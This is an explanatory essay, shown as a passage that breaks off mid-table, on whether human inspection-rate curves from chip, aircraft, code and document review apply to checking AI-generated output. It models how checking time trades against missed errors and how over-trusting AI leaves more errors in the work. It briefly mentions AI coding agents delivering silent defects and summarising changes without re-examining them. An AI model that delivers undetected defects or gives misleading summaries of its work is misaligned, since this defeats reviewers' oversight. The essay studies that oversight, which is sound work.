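# Whether human inspection-rate curves carry over to checking AI-generated output

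## What an inspection-rate curve is and what it would mean for one to carry over

An inspection-rate curve relates how fast a person checks items to the share of existing errors they find. Researchers have measured such curves for factory inspectors, programmers reviewing each other's code, and proofreaders. People who check faster find fewer errors, and some studies give a speed limit. AI systems now write text, code and documents faster than anyone can read them, and often a person still has to approve the result. Whether the older curves describe that kind of checking is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "describe" means.

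If a reviewer has eight hours to pass or reject 24 AI-written documents, each document gets twenty minutes. With 48 documents each gets ten minutes, and with 96 each gets five. Software companies have already run into this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company where the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Many of the code reviewers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) had so much trouble with the volume and pace that they found it necessary to use AI for reviewing too. Harmful approvals can still increase when screening becomes more accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper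 on governing AI output where losses can be high, gives the example of a review agency that ends up with 50% more harmful approvals because its applications triple while its error rate only halves.

Prevalence, q, is the share of checked items that contain an error. The detection probability, D(t), is the chance that a checker who spends t minutes on an item finds an error that is present in it. A miss is a failure to find such an error, and an escaped error is one still present after checking ends. If no document holds more than one error, the share of documents with an escaped error is q(1 − D(t)). A false alarm occurs when the checker marks correct content as wrong. A detection figure means little without a false-alarm figure, because a reviewer who rejects every document has a detection probability of 100%.

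### The standard curve

The usual formula for the curve is

D(t) = A(1 − e^(−t/κ))

Here t is the time spent on one item, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The mean search time, κ (kappa), is the average time it takes to find an error that can be found. The ceiling, A, is the detection probability that the checker approaches with unlimited time. It is below 1 when the checker would miss some errors no matter how long they looked.

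The exponential part comes from a simple model of visual search, which Kee (2017), in *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models to Evaluate Accuracy and Speed*, traces to work by Krendel and Wodinsky in 1960. The model assumes that each glimpse has the same chance p of finding the target, regardless of earlier glimpses. The chance of still having missed it after n glimpses is therefore (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks by the same proportion with every glimpse, and written as a function of time it is e^(−t/κ). The model treats searchers as having no memory of where they have looked, so they are as likely to return to an old spot as to try a new one. A perfectly systematic searcher never goes back, so the chance of detection rises in a straight line until the search has covered everything. People presumably fall somewhere between the two, but Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component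 model of security inspection*, note that the memoryless model typically fits inspection data well.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the same law to a worker checking an AI draft, using κ = 5 minutes as an example and effectively setting A = 1. The table shows the eight-hour day with that κ, alongside a second case in which the ceiling is 0.6. The last two columns assume that one document in ten contains an error.

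| Documents in the day | Minutes each | Errors found, A = 1 | Errors found, A = 0.6 | Escaped errors, A = 1 | Escaped errors, A = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 20 | 98% | 59% | under 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 48 | 10 | 86% | 52% | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 96 | 5 | 63% | 38% | 3.5 | 6.0 |

Increasing the inspection time from ten minutes to twenty raises detection by 12 percentage points in the first case and by 7 in the second, where 40% of the errors are never found.

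A ceiling is hard for a reviewer to notice while working. In the first ten minutes, the reviewer finds 86% of the errors they would ever find, whether A is 1 or 0.6. A reviewer who has stopped finding errors may therefore have found nearly all of them, or may have missed two in every five. Distinguishing these cases requires an independent count of the errors, which usually means an answer key, a trusted record of what is right.

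The formula also leaves out start-up time, the minutes a checker needs to understand a long contract or an unfamiliar program before finding any error in it. Suppose this takes four minutes, with κ = 5 and A = 1 as before. A twenty-minute check then finds 96% of the errors, compared with 98% under the plain formula. A five-minute check has only one minute left for searching and finds 18%, compared with 63%.

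### Search and decision

To catch an error, a checker has to find the suspect spot and then judge whether it is wrong. Inspection research calls these two parts search and decision. Ghylin and colleagues tested the split on 416 airport screeners, each of whom judged 40 X-ray images of passenger bags. They fitted an exponential search curve, plus an allowance for time not spent searching, to each screener's response times. The curves fit well, with an average r² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) above 0.8. But half the bags held a bomb, a far larger share than at a real checkpoint, and the division of time between looking and judging was inferred from the curves rather than measured directly.

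Eye tracking shows the division between searching and recognizing more directly. In *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* (El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2026), 40 people searched for objects in a virtual living room. Under a deadline, they took longer to get their eyes to the target, spent less time verifying it once there, and were less accurate. By contrast, an earlier X-ray study by McCarley, which El Iskandarani and Riggs review, found that hurried people looked at the image more sparsely but recognized the target just as well once their eyes were on it. Whether hurry impairs searching or recognizing seems to depend on the task.

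To find a defect in AI output, a checker often has to produce evidence of it rather than look at the right place on a screen. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered a silent defect, a planted error that the supplied checks did not catch. In 43 of the 71 tasks with such a defect, participants handed it on unresolved. In 34 of those 43, they never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. In five they misread that evidence, and in four they recognized the defect but failed to repair it.

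So most of the failures were search failures, but of an unusual kind. One defect was in a billing function that ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose it, nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Finding this defect requires thinking of the right test or reading the code closely, and ideas for tests may not arrive at a steady rate the way glimpses do.

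### Resource-limited and data-limited errors

In 1975, the psychologist Donald Norman and the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow called performance resource-limited when it depends mainly on effort, and data-limited when it depends mainly on the quality of the information available. *A Data‐Limit Account of Release From Masking During Speech‐on‐Speech Listening* gives a hearing test as an example of a data limit. The tone is either above the listener's threshold or not, and concentrating harder is unlikely to help.

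In checking, a resource-limited error is one that the checker misses for lack of time or attention, such as a total that does not match the rows above it. Everything needed to catch that error is on the page. A data-limited error is one that the checker lacks the information to recognize, such as an invented quotation from a book the checker does not have. Spending more time on the quotation would not help. Most checking will involve both kinds of error. *Course Handout* (Smith, 2003) quotes Norman and Bobrow's remark that "most processes have both data-limited and resource-limited regions".

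Ghylin and colleagues apply this distinction to the curve, where the rising part (κ in the formula) shows the resource limit and the flat top (A) shows the data limit. They also match search errors to the resource limit and decision errors to the data limit, which seems too simple for AI output. The eye-tracking results show that judging takes time too, so some wrong decisions are due to hurrying. And a participant who never thinks to test a refund has failed at search, perhaps because they lack knowledge that more time would not give them. It is safer to keep the two distinctions separate, using search and decision to describe where the failure occurred, and resource and data limits to describe whether more time would have prevented it.

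A data limit depends on the checker as much as on the item. Screeners who had trained on a program that teaches what threats look like recognized far more of the bombs than untrained screeners did, and took 5.7 seconds on average rather than 9.1. Similarly, a reviewer who spends ten extra minutes fetching the source behind a figure raises the highest accuracy they can reach, while one who spends that time rereading the draft only moves along the old curve. Studies that record only total minutes cannot distinguish these two effects.

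Navon (1984), in *Resources: A Theoretical Soup Stone*, argued that the notion of mental resources tends to reinforce itself, and that it may turn out to be "excess baggage" if it does not explain and predict enough. In checking, it would be circular to call an error data-limited because nobody found it, then use the data limit to explain why nobody found it. An experiment can avoid this circularity by giving some checkers more time and others more information.

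### Three degrees of transfer

"The curve carries over" can mean three things of very different strength, and arguments about AI output often run them together.

The strongest claim is that the numbers carry over. A team relies on this claim if it limits reviewers to 400 lines of code an hour and keeps that limit when an AI system starts writing the code. The claim requires both κ and A to stay the same. If κ doubles from five minutes to ten, the reviewer has to go at half the speed to keep finding 86% of the errors. If A falls to 0.6, the reviewer can't find 86% at any speed. There is no particular reason to expect both to stay the same. The Cisco case study that CM Crossroads published covered 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months ending in 2006, and any rates it found reflect those developers and the mistakes programmers made then.

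A weaker claim is that the shape carries over with new parameters. Detection still rises steeply at first and then flattens towards a ceiling, but somebody has to measure κ, A and the start-up time again for each kind of output. This claim can also fail. In the idealized version of Norman and Bobrow's curve that Smith reproduces, performance jumps once effort passes a minimum, climbs, may level off, and climbs again only after effort passes a second minimum. A document reviewer could easily produce such a curve by finding all the errors that reading the draft can reveal, then finding no more until they open the cited sources. Someone who fitted the standard formula to the first stretch would underestimate the ceiling.

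The weakest claim is that only the direction of the curve carries over, so that faster checking still means more misses. That is enough to warn a manager against doubling the number of items a worker must check in the same time, and some results need little more. Lijo shows that a worker who underestimates the AI's error rate will check no more than a well-informed one and let through no fewer errors, whatever the exact curve. But a manager cannot set a quota from the direction alone, and the direction matters little in practice where the curve is nearly flat.

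### Why AI output might be different

Four features of AI output are supposed to break the transfer, and they act on different parts of the formula.

The first is rarity. Errors become rarer as systems improve, and *Flow-by-Flow* argues that checking very accurate output can take more effort because human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. Prevalence does not appear in the standard curve D(t), so if q affects detection, κ or A must change with it.

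Plausible errors could lower the ceiling, because a checker can miss a wrong statement on every pass if it looks exactly like a right one. The lack of visible cues mostly affects κ, because nothing draws the checker to the error. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily identified faulty code when a failed check pointed to it, but missed most of the silent defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people who checked an agent's work from a log of its steps missed small but consequential errors.

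AI output may also lack an answer key. Some outputs are easy to test. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, mentions substituting a proposed solution back into its equation, which takes far less work than finding the solution. But the same paper argues that no such test exists for the tasks where AI is most useful, such as loosely specified modelling or research-level argument. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also report that users' criteria of correctness were subjective and changed. Without an answer key, the checker has nothing to compare the output against, which may lower A, and the researcher has no direct way to measure A.

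Three views of the matter follow. Each is a reconstruction from several works, though Lijo comes close to stating the first.

- The shape carries over, and what remains is to measure its parameters again on AI output.
- Plausible errors are largely data-limited, so the ceiling is low and more time does not find them.
- What matters most is how much people choose to check, which usually falls well short of what they could do. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that got a review with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

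A result from Dissanayake and colleagues shows how hard it is to choose between these views by observing ordinary behaviour. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Detection may have risen with time spent checking. Equally, the participants who knew what to look for may have found the defect and then needed several minutes to repair it, or the others may have seen no reason to go on checking. Because participants set their own pace, the averages are consistent with all three explanations.

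## What was measured on manufactured parts, code and text

Most of the older research also consists of averages from inspectors, developers and review teams who set their own pace. Researchers then compared the fast with the slow. In a few studies of manufactured goods, the experimenters set the pace, and these studies give the clearest evidence that people miss more defects when they have less time.

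### Chips at five speeds

In the early 1970s IBM had inspectors look at integrated-circuit chips through a microscope and remove any that worked electrically but had a visible flaw. Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973), in *Studies of Visual Inspection*, prepared 990 chips, about 18% of them flawed, for an experiment with nine of these inspectors. The experimenters classified the chips before and after the experiment, and the two classifications agreed on 98.2% of the chips, which gave them a fairly good answer key.

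Each inspector judged 792 chips at her normal speed, a few seconds per chip, and 792 at each of four other speeds. She kept pace using a gauge with two pointers. One pointer moved at the required speed, the other advanced whenever she made a decision, and she tried to keep them together.

| Time per chip | Faulty chips found | Flaws at the chip's edge found | Touching or narrowed features found | Good chips rejected |
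| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the normal time | 70% | 95% | 14% | 1.8% |
| Normal time | 77% | 94% | 44% | 2.2% |
| 1.5 times normal | 84% | 97% | 54% | 2.1% |
| 2 times normal | 82% | 97% | 54% | 3.1% |
| 3 times normal | 84% | 95% | 57% | 2.6% |

At normal speed the inspectors passed 23% of the faulty chips and rejected 2% of the good ones. At twice that speed they passed 30% of the faulty chips. With 50% more time than normal they passed about 17%, and extra time beyond that made no measurable difference. Overall, the time per chip varied by a factor of six, while the miss rate varied by a factor of less than two.

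Inspection-rate curves differed between types of flaw within the same job. Inspectors found nearly every chip with too little clearance at its edge, even at double speed, so extra time on those chips barely improved detection. Detection of features that touched each other or were too narrow rose from 14% to 54% as the time tripled, then almost stopped rising. Schoonard and colleagues remark that these flaws were hard to see but took little judgement once seen. The low ceiling on detection therefore came from search rather than judgement. This is another reason not to assume that more time will fix every search error.

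A single exponential curve fits the overall figures only roughly because they mix easy flaws with hard ones. If the ceiling is 83%, the average for the three slower speeds, and the curve passes through the 70% that inspectors found at double speed, it predicts 81% at normal speed, but they found 77%.

Some of the misses were also among the 27 chips, out of 990, that the experimenters had marked in advance as borderline. Leaving these out lowers the miss rate at normal speed from 23% to 16.5%, about as much as tripling the inspection time did with the borderline chips included. A detection rate can therefore depend considerably on how strictly errors are defined.

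Slowing down would have helped the factory too little to justify the extra time. Of the chips that passed inspection, 4.8% were faulty at normal speed and 3.6% at the slower speeds, so letting through a quarter fewer faulty chips would have taken 50% to 200% more inspection time. The inspectors also found the slow speeds tedious. Adding a second inspector might also have helped less than expected. Two inspectors who each miss 23% of the faulty chips would both miss only about 5% if their errors were independent, but Schoonard and colleagues found that the inspectors agreed too often for that to be true. All nine gave the same verdict on 79% of the chips.

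The effect of speed seems to extend to products other than chips. Colin Drury, a co-author of the airport-screening study, described seven studies in *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) and reported similar results whatever the product. Theoretical models only partly explained these results. Drury also gave a method for finding the most economical speed by weighing the cost of the inspector's time against the cost of errors. In later work that Kee reviews, Drury and Chi had ten people inspect printed circuit boards under different defect rates and costs, and the results supported their models of when an inspector should stop looking.

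*A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection* (Schlegel and Beneke, 1986) compared people inspecting at their own pace with people inspecting at a pace set by a machine. Under machine pacing, performance improved as viewing time increased. Once viewing time was sufficient, people did as well at the machine's pace as at their own.

See, Drury and colleagues, in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, give 20% to 30% as the typical error rate for complex inspection tasks, so it is ordinary for an inspector to miss a fifth of the defects. They also warn that too much time leads to false alarms, although in the chip experiment the rise in false alarms at slower speeds was too small to distinguish from chance. Judi See, in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, tested 82 inspectors on 140 parts of the kind used in nuclear weapons. They rejected 85%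 of the defective parts but also 35% of the acceptable ones.

### When inspectors choose their own pace

Schoonard and colleagues also ran an experiment in which inspectors worked at their normal speed instead of a set pace, and the fastest inspectors were the most accurate. A camera recorded their eye movements as they judged slides of chips. Five inspectors provided usable data for the comparison. The two who made the fewest errors took an average of 2.6 seconds per slide and needed about 9 fixations per chip, while the two who made the most errors took 4.0 seconds and needed about 15 fixations.

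Five people is a very small sample, but the reversal is easy to explain. A skilled inspector has a short mean search time, κ, and can finish sooner while still finding more. Each inspector might still do worse if hurried, even though the fast inspectors do better than the slow ones. Anyone who read a plot of these five people as an inspection-rate curve would conclude that hurrying improves accuracy.

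*Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes a larger self-paced experiment. Twelve airline inspectors examined a retired Boeing 737 and a set of test panels over two days, taking as long as they considered normal. The panels contained 117 cracks of known length that were large enough to see. Inspectors found between 22 and 77 of them and took between 15 and 95 minutes, but the time they took did not predict how many they found. One inspector found 69 cracks in 30 minutes with two false alarms, while another took 95 minutes and found 57.

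The inspector who found only 22 spent an hour on the panels. Video recordings suggest that he often noticed a crack and then dismissed it. On the aircraft itself he found 12 of the 13 most obvious flaws, one of the best results. The FAA attributes this difference to the cracks in the panels not looking the way he expected cracks to look. This resembles a data-limited error, and another hour would probably not have helped him much. For most of the others, the weak point was search. Inspectors with usable recordings noticed between 44% and 69% of the visible defects on the panels.

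Slower inspectors did better on another task, which involved 98 structural fittings called tie-clips, 24 of them cracked. Eleven inspectors each found between 12 and 21 of the cracked ones. The number found correlated strongly with the inspector's average time across all tasks (0.77) but only weakly with time spent on this one (0.44, which could be chance). Working slowly in general may have helped, but the three best performers had also inspected this type of aircraft most recently, so familiarity could explain some of the difference.

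Inspection time can also rise because an inspector finds more flaws. The FAA estimated that each reported flaw added about 25 seconds, roughly the time it takes to place a sticker and describe the flaw aloud. At an average of 24 reports per task, that adds ten minutes not spent searching. The first six inspectors also moved very slowly along their first panel, which had few cracks, apparently because they were unsure what to look for.

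Thackray also found no relationship between speed and accuracy in simulated aircraft inspections (summarized in Flight Safety Foundation, 1996). Results like these do not refute the chip experiment, because comparisons between people mix the effect of time with the effects of skill, familiarity and the number of things to report.

### Code review at Cisco

The advice to read no more than about 400 lines of code an hour comes from data with two weaknesses, which are that reviewers set their own pace and that nobody knew how many defects the code contained. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* presents the results from the point of view of Smart Bear Software, which made the review tool. In the 2,500 reviews already mentioned, Cisco's developers checked 3.2 million lines of each other's changes to a teleconferencing product. The tool recorded how many lines each review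 covered, how long it took and how many defects the reviewers logged. Reviewers' speeds varied widely, even on similar files by similar authors.

The study's main measure is defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. Density dropped sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines and was lower when reviewers read faster. The article therefore recommends reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time and staying under 300 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that a reviewer who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. It also recommends stopping after about an hour, a limit based partly on dividing the size limit by the speed limit. Cisco's reviews averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, though a few very large ones may have pulled up the average.

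Density depends on how many defects the code contains as well as on how many the reviewer misses. Simple code, such as a long list of settings, is quicker to read than intricate code and has fewer mistakes. Density would therefore be lower in faster reviews even if reviewers paid equal attention to everything. Logging and discussing defects also takes time, as placing stickers did on the aircraft, so a review may be slow because the reviewers found many defects.

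Another figure from the article shows how little we can conclude from the density curve. According to the article, reviewers should expect to find around 15 defects an hour, and more only when the review is under 150 lines. If they find exactly 15 an hour at every speed, the density per 1,000 lines is 15,000 divided by the number of lines reviewed per hour. The last two columns of the table give two explanations for the same densities.

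| Lines per hour | Defects found per hour | Defects found per 1,000 lines | Share found if all code has 100 defects per 1,000 lines | Defects present per 1,000 lines if reviewers always find 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 15 | 75 | 75% | 125 |
| 500 | 15 | 30 | 30% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 15 | 15% | 25 |

As reviewers read faster, the number of defects they find per line falls by four-fifths, while the number they find per hour stays the same. If all the code is equally faulty, fast reviewers miss a much larger share of the defects, and slowing them down would help. If reviewers find 60% of the defects at any speed, the code they read quickly had fewer defects to begin with, and slowing them down wouldn't help. At Cisco, fast reviewers probably both missed more and read cleaner code, but defects found per line and per hour can't show how much each contributed to the fall.

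If reviewers catch a constant number of defects per hour, the number they find per line falls smoothly as they read faster, which also gives no reason to set the limit at 400 or 500 lines an hour. The best limit would depend on the cost of an escaped defect and the cost of an hour of a reviewer's time.

### Authors who explain their own code

In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the code for the reviewers beforehand, and reviewers found barely any defects in these changes. AgileConnection gives two opposing explanations. Authors may have noticed and fixed their own mistakes while explaining the code, leaving few to find. Or the explanations may have made reviewers less critical, so that they checked whether the code did what the author said but not whether that was what it should do.

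To choose between the two explanations, the study examined a random sample of 300 annotated reviews. It clearly favoured the more favourable explanation, because many reviewers had argued with the annotations or considered consequences elsewhere in the code. This is decent evidence that reviewers were still paying attention, but weaker evidence that developers had removed the defects, since nobody counted how many remained. Careful developers may also be more inclined to annotate, in which case their code would have had fewer defects anyway.

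The difference matters for AI coding agents, which often describe their own changes. In the favourable reading, authors catch mistakes as they go back over their work. If an agent writes its summary without re-examining the code, that benefit disappears, but the reviewer may still be tempted to check only that the code matches the summary.

### Developers who review their own programs

Kemerer and Paulk (2009) came closer to measuring detection itself in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers record their time and defects and review their own designs and code. Compiling and testing later expose many of the defects a review missed, so the data allow an estimate of the share it caught. This estimate leaves out defects that are never found, so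 the true share is somewhat lower.

When developers reviewed at the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, they found more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two-thirds in design reviews. Developers chose their own speed, but speed still had a significant effect after the analysis controlled for their ability and other features of the process. The type of code should also confound the results less than at Cisco, because developers in this kind of training work through set assignments. Some confounding remains, since one person's solution can still be longer or messier than another's.

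Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, found that programmer ability and program size significantly affected quality, while years of experience and programming language did not. He also observed that people can hold reviews consistently and still exceed the recommended rate, so requiring a review does not guarantee that reviewers will take the recommended time.

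Programmers reviewing code they have just written need little start-up time, so 200 lines an hour may be too fast for someone who has never seen the code. But programmers may overlook a mistake in their own code because they still have the misunderstanding that caused it.

### Documents and sustained attention

NASA's inspection guidelines recommend ranges for the page rate, the number of pages a team examines per hour of its inspection meeting. The agency derived these ranges from inspections in the early 1990s. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, checked them against 2,529 inspections of written requirements, test plans, designs and code. The teams were not randomly assigned to different speeds, and the true number of defects was unknown.

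Among inspections from 1994 or earlier, the 115 that kept to the recommended page rate found 15.6 defects on average, against 7.4 for the 355 that did not. From 1995 on, the advantage disappeared. The 23 inspections that kept to the rate found 4.4 defects on average, and the 134 that did not found 4.1. An earlier analysis had shown a benefit in the newer projects too, but that benefit disappeared after Shull and Seaman corrected the meeting lengths, which some NASA centres had multiplied by the number of people present, and switched to a more suitable statistical test.

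Only 23 inspections were done at the recommended rate, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it bears directly on whether a speed limit remains useful after the work changes, and it gives little support for assuming so. With both periods combined, inspections at the recommended rate found more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort. Diminishing returns could explain this pattern, but so could differences between the documents.

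For text, a supervisor's instructions also matter. *Speed, Accuracy and Power of Attention in Prolonged Work Tasks* describes two experiments on sustained attention, though not on proofreading. When van Breukelen told people to work faster, they did so and made more errors. When Jansen told people to work more accurately, the instruction mainly changed a measure of how strongly they attended to the task, rather than reducing errors. Asking people to be careful may therefore not undo the effect of hurrying them.

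### How far the curves can be trusted

The studies differ in the features that matter most for reading a curve off the data.

| Study | Who set the pace | Number of defects present | Whose work people checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schoonard and colleagues, five speeds | Experimenters | Known, except for borderline chips | The factory's |
| FAA, test panels | Inspectors | Known | Panels made for testing |
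| AgileConnection, Cisco | Reviewers | Unknown | Colleagues' |
| Kemerer and Paulk | Developers | Estimated from later defects | Their own |
| Shull and Seaman | Inspection teams | Unknown | NASA projects' |

Of these, only the chip experiment combines a set pace with a known number of defects, so the evidence for the direction of the curve depends heavily on it. Drury's seven studies and the machine-paced experiment by Schlegel and Beneke show the same direction. Kemerer and Paulk's result on code adds some support, because speed still had an effect after they controlled for ability.

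There is less evidence for the curve's shape. In the chip experiment, the detection rate levelled off, but at very different values for different flaws. The standard formula is also less accurate when an item contains several errors. In laboratory searches that Kee reviews, it predicted the time to the first target well, but people found later targets sooner than it predicted. A curve measured on documents with one error each may therefore not apply to documents with several.

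The specific rates carry over least well. For code alone, the recommended maximum is 200 lines an hour in one study and up to 500 in another, and NASA's page rates showed no clear benefit on the agency's own later projects. Drury points out in *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* that some interventions make people trade speed against accuracy, while others improve both. A lines-per-hour limit therefore applies only to the reviewers, tools and code it was measured with, and a team that changes any of these has to measure it again.

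## The case that the curve carries over once its parameters are measured again

A team that measures its review speed again for AI-written work assumes there is a stable curve to measure. The best argument for this assumption is that the exponential formula follows from a constant chance of finding the error at each glimpse, whoever made the error. An AI system may make mistakes less often than a person does, which lowers q, and its mistakes may be harder to spot, which raises κ, but neither change alters the form of the curve.

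The chip experiment also supports this view. Its curves differed so much between kinds of flaw that anyone who wanted accurate figures already had to measure each kind separately. They would also have to measure AI-written documents separately, as another product.

Search theory has also moved between fields before. Bernard Koopman worked on it for the US Navy, and Koopman (1957) covers how to divide a limited amount of searching among the places a target might be. Inspection researchers later made a similar calculation for factories. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* uses the memoryless model to derive the speed that best balances the cost of time against the cost of errors. A companion paper, *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy*, does the same for inspectors who search in order, and notes that the data needed for the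 earlier model are easy to measure. Lijo applies this kind of calculation to a person checking an AI draft.

### Reusing the Cisco limits is a different claim

Some engineering guides apply the 2006 Cisco limits to AI code without remeasuring them. In *What Changes in Code Review When AI Writes the First Draft*, Monn recommends a cap of 400 changed lines per review and 60 minutes per session, and assumes a reading speed of 300 lines an hour. He argues that these limits depend on the reader, not on who wrote the code. He admits that this is an inference and that nobody has repeated the Cisco study on AI code, but later in the article he states that the numbers "still hold".

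Monn's argument is stronger for some limits than for others. People may well tire after an hour of reading code, whoever wrote it. But the number of lines they can check in that hour depends on how hard the errors are to find and how long the code takes to understand, and both could change when an AI system writes the code.

Shah (2026), in *Reviewing AI-Generated Code*, a guide from the coding-tool company Augment Code, says that detection falls to near zero past 400 lines. The guide cites no test of this on AI code, and the Cisco figures that Monn quotes don't establish it for human-written code either. In reviews of more than 250 lines, reviewers never logged more than 37 defects per 1,000 lines, and the average for all reviews was 32. These figures don't include the defects that reviewers missed.

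*We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* presents new data from two similar software projects, one from before the developers handed all the coding to AI and one from after. The average pull request grew from 232 lines to 817. The post concludes that reviewers now overlook more defects, but it bases this on the Cisco study and doesn't count missed defects.

*Agentic Code Review* (2026) also recommends small pull requests, but its main advice is to match the effort of a review to the harm an error would do. A configuration change might get an automatic check and a glance, while code that handles payments gets several kinds of review. This advice is much closer to search theory, where the right checking time depends on the harm a missed error would do as well as on the reader.

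### How long to check a draft

In Lijo's model, a draft contains an error with probability q, and the checker spends t minutes looking for it. Repairing an error that the checker finds takes R minutes. An error that escapes costs c minutes of somebody's time later on, and c is larger than R. The expected cost of checking, repair and escaped errors, in minutes per draft, is therefore

t + q[D(t)R + (1 − D(t))c]

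The model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and there are no false alarms. It also assumes that the ceiling is 1 and that the checker chooses t in advance.

Each extra minute of checking costs one minute. In return, the checker has some chance of finding the error during that minute, which would save c − R minutes. Under the exponential law this chance is about (q/κ)e^(−t/κ), so it shrinks as checking goes on. The checker should stop when the expected saving has fallen to one minute, which happens at

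t* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and q† is the break-even error rate. If the AI's error rate is at or below q†, even the first minute of checking isn't worthwhile, so the best checking time is zero.

In Lijo's example, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 (an escaped error takes ten hours to sort out). The break-even rate is 5/590, or 0.85%.

| AI's error rate, q | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Drafts with an escaped error |
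| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the best checking time falls by 11.5 minutes, which is κ ln 10. Any other tenfold fall saves the same amount, as long as q stays above q†. If escaped errors are costly enough, improving an AI system from 99% to 99.9% accuracy therefore saves as much checking time as improving it from 90% to 99%.

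At an error rate of 1%, the best checker in this model finds only 15% of the errors (third column). Finding more would take more time than it would save, at least when c, the time lost to each escaped error, is ten hours. With a larger c, the same checker should spend longer checking.

### Why escaped errors stay at the break-even rate

The last column hardly changes, because an extra minute of checking is useful only if there is an error left to find. If there is a 3% chance that the draft still contains an error, the next minute has about a 0.6% chance of finding it. Finding it would save 590 minutes, so that minute of checking saves about three and a half minutes on average. Once the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85%, the next minute saves only the minute it takes, and the checker should stop.

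With a less reliable AI system, the chance that a draft contains an error starts further above 0.85%, so the checker takes longer to reduce it to 0.85%, where checking stops for either system. The chance that remains is the share of drafts that go out with an error. A more reliable system therefore shortens checking without lowering that share, until its error rate drops below q†. Below q†, nobody checks, and the share falls along with the error rate. Lijo points out that this is the simplest case of Koopman's result, in which the best search leaves the same chance of a miss in every place it covers.

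In the model, making errors easier to find improves quality. If a tool that links each figure to its source halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the break-even rate would fall to 0.42%. At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. But at 1% it would rise from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because more checking would be worth the time.

The same formula shows what can go wrong when a team doesn't measure κ again. Suppose κ was 5 minutes for human drafts and is 10 for AI drafts, but the team still spends 12.3 minutes on each. If one draft in ten contains an error, 2.9% of drafts would go out with an error, more than three times the intended rate. The total expected loss would be less than two minutes per draft above the minimum, so most of the harm would fall on whoever receives the errors.

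### Over-trust

Suppose the AI's error rate is 10% and the checker believes it is 1%. They spend 0.8 minutes on each draft instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of the drafts go out with an error. Since they also make fewer repairs, they finish each draft about 12 minutes sooner. But the additional errors take up an average of 46 minutes per draft later on, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

Lijo gives a general formula for this loss when the checker still does some checking, κ(m − 1 − ln m), where m is the factor by which the checker underestimates the error rate. The formula gives a much smaller loss for overestimating the rate. A checker who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses only 7 minutes per draft.

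These figures depend on the exponential law, but the direction of the effect is the same under any detection curve. The expected benefit of an extra minute of checking is proportional to the error rate the checker believes in. Lowering that belief reduces the benefit without changing the value of the checker's time, so it can't make longer checking more attractive. Since less checking can't find more errors, over-trust usually makes checking faster and leaves more errors in the work, and it never makes checking slower or leaves fewer errors. This assumes that checkers weigh benefit against time sensibly, given what they believe. How people actually choose their effort is a separate question.

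Measuring the error rate instead of relying on a belief about it takes a lot of work. A team would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind, and find every one correct, to be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 0.85%.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers checking AI-written financial briefs. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter ending June 30, 2026. The companies filed these results after the AI models' training data ended, so the AI models couldn't have memorized them. Each brief contained either no error or one that Lijo had planted, such as a figure from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything in the brief.

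In the first part, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 faulty drafts at each number. The last column of the table shows what an exponential curve predicts with Lijo's estimated mean search time of 3.1 lookups.

| Lookups | Errors caught | Exponential curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
| 3 | 48% | 62% |
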